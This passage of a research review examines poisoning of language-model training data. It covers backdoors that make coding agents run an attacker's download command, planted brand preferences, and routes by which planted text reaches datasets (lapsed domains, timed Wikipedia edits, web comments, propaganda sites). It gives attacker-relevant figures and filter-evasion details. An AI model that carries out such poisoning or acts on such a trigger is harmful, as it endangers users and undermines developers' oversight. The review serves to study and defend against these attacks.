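Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor that would be more useful to criminals and spies. It makes a coding agent issue a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, with a poison rate of 0.1%. They then turned each model into a command-line agent, which takes a request in English and answers with a command for the computer to run.

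All the post-training data was clean. The models trained first on about 150,000 sample answers, roughly half of them about command-line work, and then on some 9,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Finally, they practised on 200 tasks that software could mark automatically, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

For each trigger, the researchers wrote about 1,000 test requests that didn't appear in the poison. One trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, and the other was a rare string. The agent tried each request 32 times, and the main results count a success if any of the 32 answers contained the attacker's command. The appendix also reports how often a single try succeeded. These are the averages of three training runs, after all post-training:

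| Model size | Ordinary path, any of 32 tries | Ordinary path, single try | Rare string, any of 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues defend the 32-try measure by arguing that a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an attacker with many possible victims, but the single-try figure better describes the risk to one user making one request.

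The two measures also show that the successes were clustered. If every try with the rare string had the same independent 1.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries would be 1 − 0.982³² = 44%, but the actual figure was 10.5%. Some requests must have set off the backdoor repeatedly, and more often in some of the three trained models than in others, while most requests never did. So an attacker can't count on repetition to make up for a low success rate.

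The gap between the triggers is hard to interpret because they were tested on different kinds of request. The requests with ordinary paths asked the agent to set something up, and in at least some of them fetching a remote script was a natural way to do it. The requests with the rare string were for unrelated jobs, such as checking files, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloading or installing. The path may well be a better trigger, but it was also tested on requests that made the attack easier.

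Models trained without poison never issued the command. The poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of answers when the researchers removed the rare string from the test requests, and never on a standard set of command-line tasks. Those checks don't show how often the path-triggered agents would issue the command on a setup request that mentioned some other company.

Post-training did more to reveal this backdoor than to remove it. With the ordinary path, the 4-billion-parameter model's 32-try figure averaged 30.2% straight after pretraining, ranging from 1.3% to 85.0% across the three runs. After training on sample answers, it averaged 92.0%, and the two later stages barely changed it. The model had probably learned the association during pretraining but could not follow the format of an agent's conversation until clean training taught it to.

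The style of the poison made an even larger difference. When the researchers used invented conversations, much as Zhang and colleagues had, the 4-billion-parameter agent's figures were 3.2% for the path and 0.0% for the rare string. The high figures came from prose that stated the association as a fact. If the researchers had tried only conversations, they might have concluded that clean post-training removes nearly all of this threat. A failed attack in such an experiment is therefore weak evidence of safety, because a better-designed attack may succeed.

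#### How many documents that took

Hu and colleagues also trained 4-billion-parameter models with less poison, using the rare string, and report that 50,000 documents made up 0.01% of the data. The 0.1% rate in their main experiments therefore works out to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times the well-known figure of 250.

Each low-dose result comes from a single training run. The fair comparison is with the matching run at 0.1%, which scored 20.0%, higher than the three-run average of 10.5%.

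| Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Any of 32 tries | Single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The 32-try figure fell from 20.0% to 1.4% when the team used 2,500 documents, and was slightly lower with 50,000. More poison should not make the attack less effective, and the researchers attribute the result to random variation between runs. In five more runs with 250 documents, covering all three model sizes, the agents never issued the command.

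Counting documents exaggerates the difference from the gibberish experiment, because Hu's documents were much shorter. If 500,000 of them held 100 million tokens, they averaged 200 tokens each, against 1,680 for Souly's. Measured in tokens, the main experiments still used about 240 times as much poison. But the 2,500-document run, with about 500,000 tokens, used only slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish. That run produced a harmful command in 7 answers out of 10,000, whereas Souly's backdoor worked at every model size.

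So the 250-document result doesn't carry over to this more dangerous behaviour, and these runs don't show what the real threshold is. For the ordinary path, the more effective trigger, the researchers tested the 4-billion-parameter model only at 250 documents, where the result was 0%, and at about 500,000, where it was 92.7%. The smaller 1.7-billion-parameter agent reached 20.8% with the rare string when trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents, but averaged 4.0% with about ten times as many poisoned documents in a larger dataset. Poison also made up a smaller share of the data in the 40-billion-token run, 0.025% against 0.1%, so neither the number of documents nor their share explains the higher score, which comes from a single run and may be luck.

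At the inclusion probability that Graf and colleagues estimate for web comments, an attacker would need about 385 million attempts to get 500,000 documents into the dataset, compared with 192,000 for 250 documents. The earlier example used an invented 10% chance that the criminal's backdoor would survive. These results suggest that a very large dose could make survival much more likely, but he would then have a much lower chance of getting enough poison into the dataset.

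### Brand preferences that mostly fade

Marketers and propagandists want to manipulate a model's beliefs, but the evidence that this works after post-training is weaker. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. They planted a preference for one of two competitors, using three pairs from earlier work by Zhang and colleagues: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. The poison consisted of short questions and answers like those that might appear in a comment section.

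To test a model, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to two answers that were identical except that the company names had changed places. They used 20 comparisons for each pair of companies, none of which had appeared in the poison. A score of 50% would mean no overall preference, and the clean models scored slightly above that. Post-training consisted only of training on sample answers from public chat and safety datasets. The table gives the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points, with poison at 0.1% of the tokens:

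| Model size | Increase before post-training | Increase after post-training | Share of the effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Before post-training, the poison shifted every model by about the same amount. Even a dose of 0.001%, roughly 520,000 tokens for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raised the preference by 11.2 points. After post-training, little of the effect remained. The increases at that size were 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points for the low, middle and high doses, so ten or a hundred times as much poison no longer had a clearly larger effect. When the researchers removed the question-and-answer labels, which would make the poison harder to filter out, the 1.3-billion-parameter model ended up 0.3 points below the clean one.

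A shift of two or three points could still matter to a seller whose product comes up in millions of conversations. But with so few test questions, some of the shift may be chance, and the test didn't measure whether the model would recommend the product.

### Why the two 2026 experiments disagree

Hu and colleagues found that poison survived post-training better in larger models, while Graf and colleagues found the opposite. The disagreement matters because commercial models are far larger than the ones either team tested, and extending the two trends leads to opposite conclusions about them.

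Part of the difference could come from the measurements. Counting any success in 32 tries produces high percentages, but it can't explain the trend, since Hu's single-try figures also rise with size, from 0.7% to 50.9%. A change of format may explain some of the drop in the Graf experiment. The researchers tested each pretrained model in the same format as its poison, then tested the post-trained version in a chat format that the poison didn't use. But Hu's models also successfully transferred what they had learned to an unfamiliar format.

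A fixed command may persist through post-training more easily than a planted opinion. Clean post-training data is unlikely to contain the attacker's trigger, so it doesn't show the model how to respond properly to the trigger. But the data probably contains many even-handed answers to questions about products, companies and disputed claims. If larger models learn even-handedness faster from the same examples, they would also lose a planted preference faster.

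But this is probably not the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues used almost the same likelihood test in 2024, and their planted preferences survived two stages of post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The content of post-training is a better candidate, because it differed in all three experiments. Hu's agents spent much of post-training learning to issue commands, which gave the planted command more chances to appear. Graf's models were trained on newer chat and safety data than Zhang's, and that data may have been better at correcting one-sided answers. The number of stages seems less important, because the later stages changed very little in Hu's experiment.

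Repetition could also contribute. Graf and colleagues used 40 short texts for each preference, so a large model must have been trained on each text thousands of times, whereas Hu's poison covered a wide range of topics. Repeated wording may teach a model a habit that depends on that wording, which a change of format would disrupt. But Zhang's team also used only 40 questions per comparison and found that the preferences persisted.

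The two teams' experiments overlap only between about 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters, where the results are noisy. With the ordinary path, Hu's three 0.6-billion-parameter agents ranged from 0.5% to 30.6%. A direct test would plant a preference and a command in models of several sizes, then give them all the same post-training. Until someone runs that test, the safest reading is that survival depends on the planted behaviour and the training recipe together, and that neither team's trend can be extended to commercial models with much confidence.

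### Hand-placed poison in small models

In every pretraining experiment described here, the researchers put the poison directly into the training data, so the experiments didn't test whether a crawler would collect it from the web or it would get past a developer's filters. A result such as 92.7% applies only once an attacker has got half a million documents into a dataset.

Placing poison by hand can also help the attack because the researchers usually scattered it at random through the whole of pretraining, so the model kept training on it until the end. Real poison might arrive in a single crawl or be concentrated on a few sites. If it came early in training, later clean text could weaken its effect, as in the Pythia runs. Many developers also finish pretraining with a stage that emphasises high-quality data, and Hu and colleagues say nobody knows how that would affect their backdoor.

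The experiments are also limited by model size. Souly's largest model had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. NIST describes a model about 40 times larger on both counts, with 520 billion parameters and perhaps 11 trillion training tokens. In the experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough even as their share of the training data fell 22-fold. In the larger model's training data, their share would be another 42 times smaller, which is below anything the team tested.

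The estimate for the harmful command is more uncertain, because Hu's main experiments used the same dataset size for all three models and so can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the dataset. An attacker targeting an 11-trillion-token dataset might need about 500,000 documents if the number matters, or fewer if larger models really are easier to poison, but would need about 55 million if the share matters. An intelligence service might consider publishing 500,000 documents, but somebody would probably notice an attempt to publish 55 million.

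The test agents were also poor assistants. Even without poison, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced exactly the expected command on only 11.9% of a standard set of tasks. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because the success rate was still rising at the largest size they tested. But a model with a better understanding of computer security could equally hesitate before running an unknown program, and tests on a 4-billion-parameter model can't settle the question. The team also planted only one fixed command. They didn't test subtler behaviours, such as adding a security flaw tailored to each user's code, which may take more poison to teach or may not survive at all.

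The evidence is limited largely because these experiments are expensive. Pretraining a single 4-billion-parameter model occupied 16 high-end graphics processors for four and a half days, so the low-dose results come from single runs. Only large developers can afford to repeat the experiment at commercial scale. Zhang and colleagues proposed that they do so safely by planting harmless backdoors at several doses in an ordinary training run, then checking which ones remain in the finished model. That would replace the extrapolations with a measurement of how much poison survives training, but it wouldn't test whether an attacker could get poison into the dataset, since the developer would put it there.

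## Measurements of whether planted text reaches the training data

Carlini and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a large literature on poisoning assumed an attacker could alter the training data, so they tested whether an outsider could. They examined two routes, lapsed web domains and timed edits to Wikipedia, and concluded that an attacker with little money or skill could use either. Their evidence consists of domain prices, download logs, edit histories and a simulated attack on a private copy of a dataset. They did not poison any public dataset.

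### Expired domains in image datasets

LAION-400M lists the web addresses of about 400 million pictures, each with a caption. An attacker can buy lapsed domains on such a list and replace the pictures. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the list's compilers and its later users get different pictures under the same caption.

The team looked up every domain in ten such datasets in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, then checked whether it was for sale. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 pictures, or the same share of COYO-700M, a similar list. Older lists are more exposed. Expired domains held 6.48% of the pictures in PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010, compared with 0.71% of those in LAION-400M. Even a new list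 can be exposed. On the day COYO-700M came out, less than $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of it, because compiling the list had taken nearly a year and some domains had lapsed in the meantime.

Controlling old domains helps an attacker only if people still download from them. The team bought six domains per dataset, answered every picture request with an error and logged the traffic for a year. To exclude ordinary crawlers, they counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the pictures the dataset listed on their domains, and if at least half of its requests were for listed pictures. Even by this strict test, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads.

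They then simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten chosen pictures, they swapped in 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, using domains that cost less than $1,000 in total. The image model they trained on this copy gave 60% of the chosen pictures the wrong label the attackers wanted. In a second test, a safety filter flagged about 90% of the chosen harmless pictures as unsafe.

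Language models are less exposed to this trick because Common Crawl stores the text of each page, so everyone who downloads a given crawl gets the same copy. Someone who buys a lapsed domain could still put poisoned text there for the next crawl to collect, but it would have to get through curation like text from any other page.

Since split-view poisoning had been possible for years, Carlini and colleagues also checked whether somebody had already done it by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In CC3M, a dataset of 3.3 million captioned pictures, they found one such domain, owned by a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, 175 million pictures had changed within months of the release. The team checked a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed pictures, and found nothing malicious. This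 is good evidence against a large attack on these two datasets before late 2022, but the search could have missed someone who bought a few small domains.

### Edits timed to Wikipedia's snapshots

Wikipedia asks developers not to crawl its live site and instead offers them regular copies of the whole encyclopedia. A malicious edit ends up in a copy only if it is live when the article is copied. Copying starts on published dates and goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could use earlier copies to predict when a given article would be copied, in most cases to within about half an hour.

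The study used 18 months of edit history to measure how long bad edits last, without making any new edits. About 32% of reversions took more than an hour. It then estimated that at least 6.5% of well-timed edits would end up in a copy, counting only edits made before the earliest time the article could have been copied and still in place after the latest.

By that figure, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned articles in one copy needs to make about 3,800 malicious edits, nearly all within a day. He can't spread them over several months, because any edit that volunteers revert before the copy is made won't appear in it. Carlini and colleagues concede that bans and limits on editing speed would probably stop anyone from poisoning 6.5% of the encyclopedia. A smaller, more careful campaign seems feasible, particularly on articles that few people watch.

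Wikipedia also makes up only a small part of most modern training sets. Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the training data of the open Olmo models, whereas pages from Common Crawl make up about 97%.

### What the maintainers changed

A file hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file changes the code. If a dataset lists the hash of every original picture, a download program can discard any picture that no longer matches. Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing hashes to the maintainers of all ten datasets. CC3M, its larger successor CC12M and four LAION datasets now do so. The team also added a hash-checking option to the download program that sent about three-quarters of the requests they logged.

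Checking hashes is optional because it discards much of the data. Of CC3M's 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Harmless changes, such as resizing a picture, also break the match. A user who requires matching hashes therefore trains on a third of the dataset, and Carlini and colleagues say that many people prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one. Three large datasets published after the team's first warning still came without hashes.

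The paper's peer reviewers objected that the attack works only on datasets that lack standard protection. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked it. Both points seem fair. The weakness is simple and has a well-known remedy, but it persists because the remedy removes so much usable data.

For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying the articles in random order over 24 hours. They estimate this would protect 89.5% of articles from a randomly timed edit. A more thorough remedy is to hold each copy for a day and apply the corrections trusted editors make in the meantime. This would catch 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% after five minutes. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the team reports no change to the snapshots.

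Neither remedy would affect an edit that volunteers have no reason to revert. *Small edits, large models* (2026) documents how the work of the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a group that expands the encyclopedia's coverage of animal welfare, influenced language models. The group's edits are factual, follow Wikipedia's rules and have survived ordinary review.

### From a comment box to a training set

Most training text comes from ordinary websites, where an attacker can't buy the domain or predict the hour of the crawl but may be able to leave a comment. Graf and colleagues estimated how likely planted comments are to reach the training data. Rather than post on live sites, they took pages that Common Crawl had collected in late 2025, replaced the real comments with their own, and ran the altered pages through the public tools that produced Dolma 3.

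| Step | Share that passes | Share of all crawled pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page carries comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The last three steps make up the curation term in the inclusion formula, and together they let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them. A further step that removes duplicate documents made no difference. The paper's introduction gives the final result as 0.15% instead of 0.13% without explaining why, but the difference matters little. To place 250 documents, an attacker would need to try about 167,000 pages at 0.15%, compared with 192,000 at 0.13%.

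For the first step, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages for traces of common comment software. This probably overstates how many pages an attacker could post on, because a page that displays comments may not accept one from a stranger. In an appendix, the researchers count 372,883 pages with comments, of which 84,429, or 23%, accept posts without an account. Those pages can't all come from the sample in the main text, since 3.4% of that sample is about 6,200 pages, so combining the two figures is risky. If the 23% does apply, the inclusion probability falls to about 0.03%. An attacker could register accounts, but would need to do so on many separate sites. Graf and colleagues add that some sites have protection against bots that can't be seen in a stored page.

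For the second step, the researchers planted short company comparisons, averaging 37.5 words, of the same kind as in their brand-preference experiment. They also posted comments on a private copy of WordPress, the software behind 85.2% of the pages with comments, to confirm that such text ends up in the page a crawler saves.

The filters in the last three steps process each page as a whole, and a comment is usually a small part of a page, so its survival depends mostly on which page the attacker chooses. Pages with their natural comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more than the 5.5% for altered pages. When the researchers had a language model reword planted comments over several rounds, with feedback from the filters, survival didn't improve significantly. Choosing pages carefully would help an attacker more. The English-language filters alone remove about 60% of the pages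 that reach them, and an attacker could avoid most of that loss by commenting only on pages in English.

### How many comments an attacker would need

The figure of 192,000 pages includes all those without comments, where the attacker has nothing to do. If he goes straight to pages that accept comments, the first step drops out of the calculation:

250 / (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300 posts

Both figures are for the same job and differ only by rounding, since 3.4% of 192,000 pages is about 6,500. Graf and colleagues consider even the larger number practical for someone with automated commenting software. A few thousand posts would certainly cost little, but the calculation depends on several assumptions that favour the attacker.

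The estimate assumes that every comment appears and stays up until the crawl, but Graf and colleagues did not measure moderation. If, hypothetically, spam filters and moderators stopped nine in ten comments, the attacker would need ten times as many posts, or about 63,000.

It also treats a comment as equal to one of the documents in the 250-document experiment, which averaged 1,680 tokens. At the usual rate of about four tokens for three words, a 37.5-word comment has 50 tokens. So 250 comments would contain 12,500 tokens of planted text, compared with 420,000 in the experiment. To match that, the attacker would need 8,400 comments in the dataset and about 212,000 posts.

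That larger number may be too high. Part of each long document was ordinary text, which the page around a comment would already supply, and the number of separate examples may matter more than the number of tokens. Nobody has tested whether 250 short examples are enough. An attacker could write longer comments, but a long passage of random characters would be easy for a moderator to spot and would take up more of the page that the filters examine.

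The calculation also combines figures for two different kinds of poison. The 250-document figure came from gibberish, while the 5.5% survival rate came from fluent product comparisons, which are well disguised. The next table shows how much the result depends on the attacker's goal, using the same survival rates throughout and ignoring moderation.

| What must end up in the dataset | Comments included | Posts on pages with comments | Randomly chosen pages |
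|---|---|---|---|
| As many documents as in the gibberish experiment | 250 | 6,300 | 192,000 |
| As many tokens as in the gibberish experiment | 8,400 | 212,000 | 6.5 million |
| As many documents as in the main tests of a harmful command | 500,000 | 12.6 million | 385 million |

A single operator could plausibly manage the first two rows. The third would take a spam campaign so large that the makers of comment software would probably notice. Graf and colleagues observe that 0.13% of Common Crawl exceeds Wikipedia's whole share of Dolma 3, but an attacker would have to comment on every suitable page in the crawl to insert that much.

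### Other filters, and a check on real pages

Dolma 3 is one of many pipelines, and results vary widely between them. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the output of protest tools through public pipelines, also tested 1,904 ordinary pages straight from Common Crawl. C4, FineWeb and DCLM are public training sets with published filtering rules. C4's filters kept 15.3% of the pages, FineWeb's kept 8.7% and DCLM's kept 0.2%. If pages with comments fared like these, an attacker would need about 2,300 posts under C4, 4,000 under FineWeb and 174,000 under DCLM, instead of 6,300. The DCLM figure is uncertain because 0.2% of the sample is about four pages. Still, the choice of filter changes the number of posts needed far more than the difference between 0.13% and 0.15% does.

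Strict filters remove more poison mainly because they remove more of everything. Zhang and colleagues collected text and code from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers plausible material with deliberate mistakes. Annotators found at least one error, such as an invented fact or broken logic, in 68% of a sample. The share of the text that survived filtering ranged from 0.1% under DCLM to 50.8% under C4. Most of FineWeb's removals came from a single rule that most words must contain a letter, and that rule removed genuine technical documentation even more often. A public code filter passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of real code from GitHub.

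Formatting can matter more than meaning in whether a page passes the filters. The researchers built pages of machine-generated nonsense and changed one feature at a time. When paragraphs ended with full stops, 91.9% of the pages passed FineWeb's filters, compared with 16.4% when they didn't. Classifiers trained to recognise quality were no better at separating true text from false, and one scored Poison Fountain's text slightly above FineWeb's own. Text from three poisoning attacks in earlier research also passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of its clean counterparts. Curation therefore discards most pages, planted or not, but an attacker who submits enough of them will get some through.

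Zhang and colleagues also checked eight public web addresses where Reddit users had said protest tools were running. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl archived the tools' output from three of them, 564 distinct documents in total. It archived no such output from the other five. One site blocked AI crawlers, another limited how often they could visit, a third needed a browser to display its text, a fourth served ordinary blog posts, and Common Crawl never recorded the fifth.

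Only one of the three, a trap called Nepenthes that leads crawlers through endless generated pages, was running early enough for its pages to appear in FineWeb. Two crawls had captured 36 of its pages, and the team found one of them in the FineWeb documents from those crawls. Their reconstruction of FineWeb's filters had passed 3.0% of the trap's archived pages, which would put about one of the 36 in FineWeb. One page could have got through by chance, and its text was too incoherent to teach a model anything in particular. But the find confirms that planted text has passed from a website into a released training set.

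### Rewriting and advertisements

Some developers now use a language model to rewrite crawled pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects planted text, Graf and colleagues inserted four kinds of it into pages that had passed all the filters, then had a small OpenAI model paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

Paraphrasers treat odd strings as noise and remove most of them, but they keep most fluent statements. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, and examples meant to teach a model to repeat its instructions survived in 1.0%. Claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%. Harmful answers survived in 70%, but the trigger meant to elicit them survived in only 6.7%.

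If a developer trained only on rewritten pages, an attacker would need more than 500,000 posts to plant a gibberish backdoor, up from 6,300. A marketer or propagandist would need only about 50% more posts. Rewriting therefore works best against backdoors with strange triggers and worst against belief manipulation, although the planted preferences that survive it may still fade in post-training. A developer who trained on both the originals and the rewritten pages would also keep the original poison.

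Graf and colleagues found that automated advertising is close to useless for poisoning text, even though an advertiser can pay to appear on thousands of sites at once. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. Nearly 93% were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl doesn't run it. None of the slots contained a text advertisement.

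The researchers then opened 10,000 pages in a real browser. Three-quarters of the ad slots displayed their contents in a sealed frame whose text the surrounding page can't read. Another 5.6% put text on the page itself, but it was automatic topic suggestions or stray code, not text written by an advertiser. The study left out sponsored articles, which publishers place on their own pages and which a crawler presumably couldn't distinguish from other articles.

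### Barriers that outsiders can't measure

Public measurements don't cover what happens inside commercial pipelines. AI companies that run their own crawlers don't publish what they fetch or keep. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation of Russian propaganda in web data, warns that text in Common Crawl may never reach a given model. Meta, for example, applies its own deduplication, filtering and quality scoring.

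Private filters may be better than public ones, but some evidence suggests that they let harmful material through. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) gave commercial models from 2024 coding requests that a programmer might make, and on average 4.24% of the resulting code contained malicious web addresses. The researchers infer from this output that scam sites have contaminated training data at scale, though they did not see the data itself. The owners of those sites presumably wanted to defraud people, so this would be accidental contamination more than deliberate poisoning, but developers would have to filter out much the same kind of material in either case.

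Other barriers depend on choices that developers rarely disclose. Text licensed from a publisher doesn't come through a crawl, so an outsider would have to get claims past an editor. Text licensed from a discussion site has less protection, because anyone can post there. Synthetic data, which is written by a model, contains planted text only if that model had already learned the text or received it as input.

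A developer may also train on only a sample of the pages that pass curation. If it uses one page in five, the attacker needs five times as many posts to get the same number into the training data. Developers can also repeat text from sources they consider especially good, so each document an attacker plants in one of those sources may count more than once.

An attack that succeeds at every other stage can still fail because of timing. The planted text has to be online when the crawler visits, and the developer has to use that crawl. Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model that DFRLab examined, has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, so a campaign that began in 2024 came too late for it. The attacker would then have to keep the pages or comments online for the next model, whose cutoff he doesn't know.

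### Small languages, narrow topics and open datasets

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) searched the FineWeb datasets for articles from state-controlled media and found that they made up a substantial share of the web data in several languages, up to 17.8% in Uyghur. Most of the poisoning experiments poisoned 0.1% of the training data. State outlets also write for human readers, and their articles aren't necessarily poison. But the figure shows that one kind of publisher with its own interests can supply a large part of a model's training data in a language with little other text, without hiding anything from the filters.

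Wikipedia's smaller editions are also easier targets. Carlini and colleagues repeated their calculation for 35 other languages, and in 22 of them a timed edit was more likely to stay in the copy than it was in English. The median likelihood was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so the schedule is easier to predict. Multilingual training sets also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia. However, the English filters in Dolma 3 would discard most pages in these languages, so the attack depends on a developer who wants text in them.

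An attacker may also need fewer pages if the topic is narrow, because the training data will contain little text that contradicts them. Inventing facts about an obscure medical device, for example, is easier than changing a model's answers about Boeing. A narrow topic doesn't make any single page more likely to pass the filters.

An open dataset's sources and filters are public, and an attacker can search the published data to see whether his text got in. He can't search a commercial model's training data, so failed and successful attempts look the same until the model is released. Graf and colleagues say it remains unclear how much attackers could gain from the information open datasets provide. Openness also helps defenders, since outsiders can search the same data. Zhang and colleagues could confirm that the Nepenthes page was in FineWeb only because the dataset is public.

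### Defences before training begins

A hash can reveal changes to a file that someone has already vetted. Pages on the open web have no vetted original to compare with, and they change for many innocent reasons. Carlini and colleagues call any decision about which domains to trust "ad-hoc at best".

Graf and colleagues suggest changing the extraction step to deal with planted comments. The software could remove comments from a page before curation, or filter them separately, so that a planted comment no longer gets into the dataset just because it is on the same page as a good article. This is the right step to change, because they found that a comment has little effect on whether curation keeps its page. The drawback is with forums, where users' posts are the main content and a developer may want to keep them.

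A provenance check uses information about where text came from. Graf and colleagues propose giving less weight to pages that accept posts without an account. If their two counts can be combined, those pages make up about 0.8% of the crawl, so a developer could drop them all and lose little text. Attackers would then have to register accounts or set up their own websites. Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and treating newly added comments as riskier, although this would also affect legitimate comments when they first appear. They tested none of these proposals.

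At least one developer already filters training data by source and topic. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on building a multilingual model, reports extra filtering of Russian-language data to keep out state propaganda. The developers believe they were the first to do this in language-model training. Someone has to decide which sources and subjects are suspect, and such a filter will work better against a known network of sites than against scattered comments.

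Developers could also block sites that protesters openly name as poisoned in their posts, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. All three sites that the researchers traced into Common Crawl came from such posts. But Poison Fountain lets other website owners pass its material to crawlers under their own addresses, and it generates new text for every request, so a list of known sites or passages would miss much of it.

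Checking whether the content is true would be a more general defence, but nobody can yet do it reliably at scale. Zhang and colleagues asked six language models to find the errors in Poison Fountain's output, using the same instructions as three human annotators. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, the humans scored 0.92 with one another, while the models' agreement with the humans ranged from 0.16 to 0.57. For code, a program could at least check that the functions a file calls exist. Broken logic, the most common fault in the sample, is harder to detect.

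Website owners can reduce the chance that a crawler collects planted text by requiring accounts, limiting how fast one visitor can post and removing repetitive comments. Most of the pages with comments run on WordPress, so stricter default settings there could protect many of them at once. Owners already have a reason to take these steps, because readers dislike comment spam.

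## Russian propaganda sites and chatbot answers

Propagandists who own websites don't need to post in other people's comment sections. The operators of the Pravda network, a group of sites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages, post thousands of articles a day that almost nobody reads. Several research groups suspect that the articles are aimed at language models. In March 2025, a widely cited audit reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of their answers.

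### Thousands of articles a day

The network began in April 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024 and named its administrator as TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites carry no original reporting. Software copies articles from Russian state media, such as RT and TASS, and from pro-Russian Telegram channels, then translates them for sites aimed at particular countries, languages or politicians.

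NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted about 150 domains in the pro-Russia network (*A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, 2025). The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation, found 182 domains and subdomains but only 97 distinct sites (*A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops*, 2025).

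The often-quoted figure of 3.6 million articles a year is the Project's estimate. Its researchers picked ten of the 97 sites at random, counted 2,134 articles published on them over 48 hours in early 2025, and scaled that up to the whole network and a full year. A single Serbian-language site published 1,112 of those articles, and without it the same method gives about 2 million a year. But the Project considers its estimate too low because the sample missed some of the busiest sites, including one aimed at the United States that published 3,474 articles in 48 hours.

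NewsGuard repeated the figure as a total for 2024 and wrote that the articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems". Neither group measured how many of them were. In NewsGuard's audit, chatbots cited 92 different articles.

The network has few human readers. NewsGuard quotes traffic estimates of 955 visitors a month for one of its English-language sites, compared with 14.4 million for RT's. The network's Telegram channels average 43 followers.

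### Who the articles are for

The American Sunlight Project reasoned from this mismatch between output and readership that the operators may be publishing for software. The sites are also unpleasant to use, with no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling, which suggests that the operators don't care about human visitors. The Project calls the tactic LLM grooming, which means mass-publishing content to get language models to repeat it.

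The Project wrote only that the operators "may" have built the network for this purpose. It also considered that they might simply want to saturate the web with pro-Russian content, or to exploit people's tendency to believe a claim they see in several places. Cheap automation could also explain the poor design.

DFRLab is more confident, calling the intention to influence models almost certain. It points out that the English-language site gives crawlers a full directory of its pages, which makes them easy to collect. However, ordinary publishers do the same to help search engines, and Viginum found that the network's operators work hard to raise their search rankings. A high ranking brings in human readers as well as chatbots that search the web. The network started about seven months before ChatGPT was released, so it is unlikely to have been created to influence chatbots, although they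 may explain why it expanded later.

The most direct evidence of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow. At a round table in the city in January 2025, he said that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". He complained that existing models had learned from Western media, so he evidently had chatbots' training in mind as well as their web searches.

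The Pravda sites republish stories that Dougan invented, but NewsGuard doesn't show that he runs them or that TigerWeb shares his plan. He also had a reason to boast. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. Dougan's remarks are good evidence that he saw the opportunity to influence models. It is plausible that the network's operators have the same motive, since reaching models costs them almost nothing extra, but this is still an inference.

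### NewsGuard's audit

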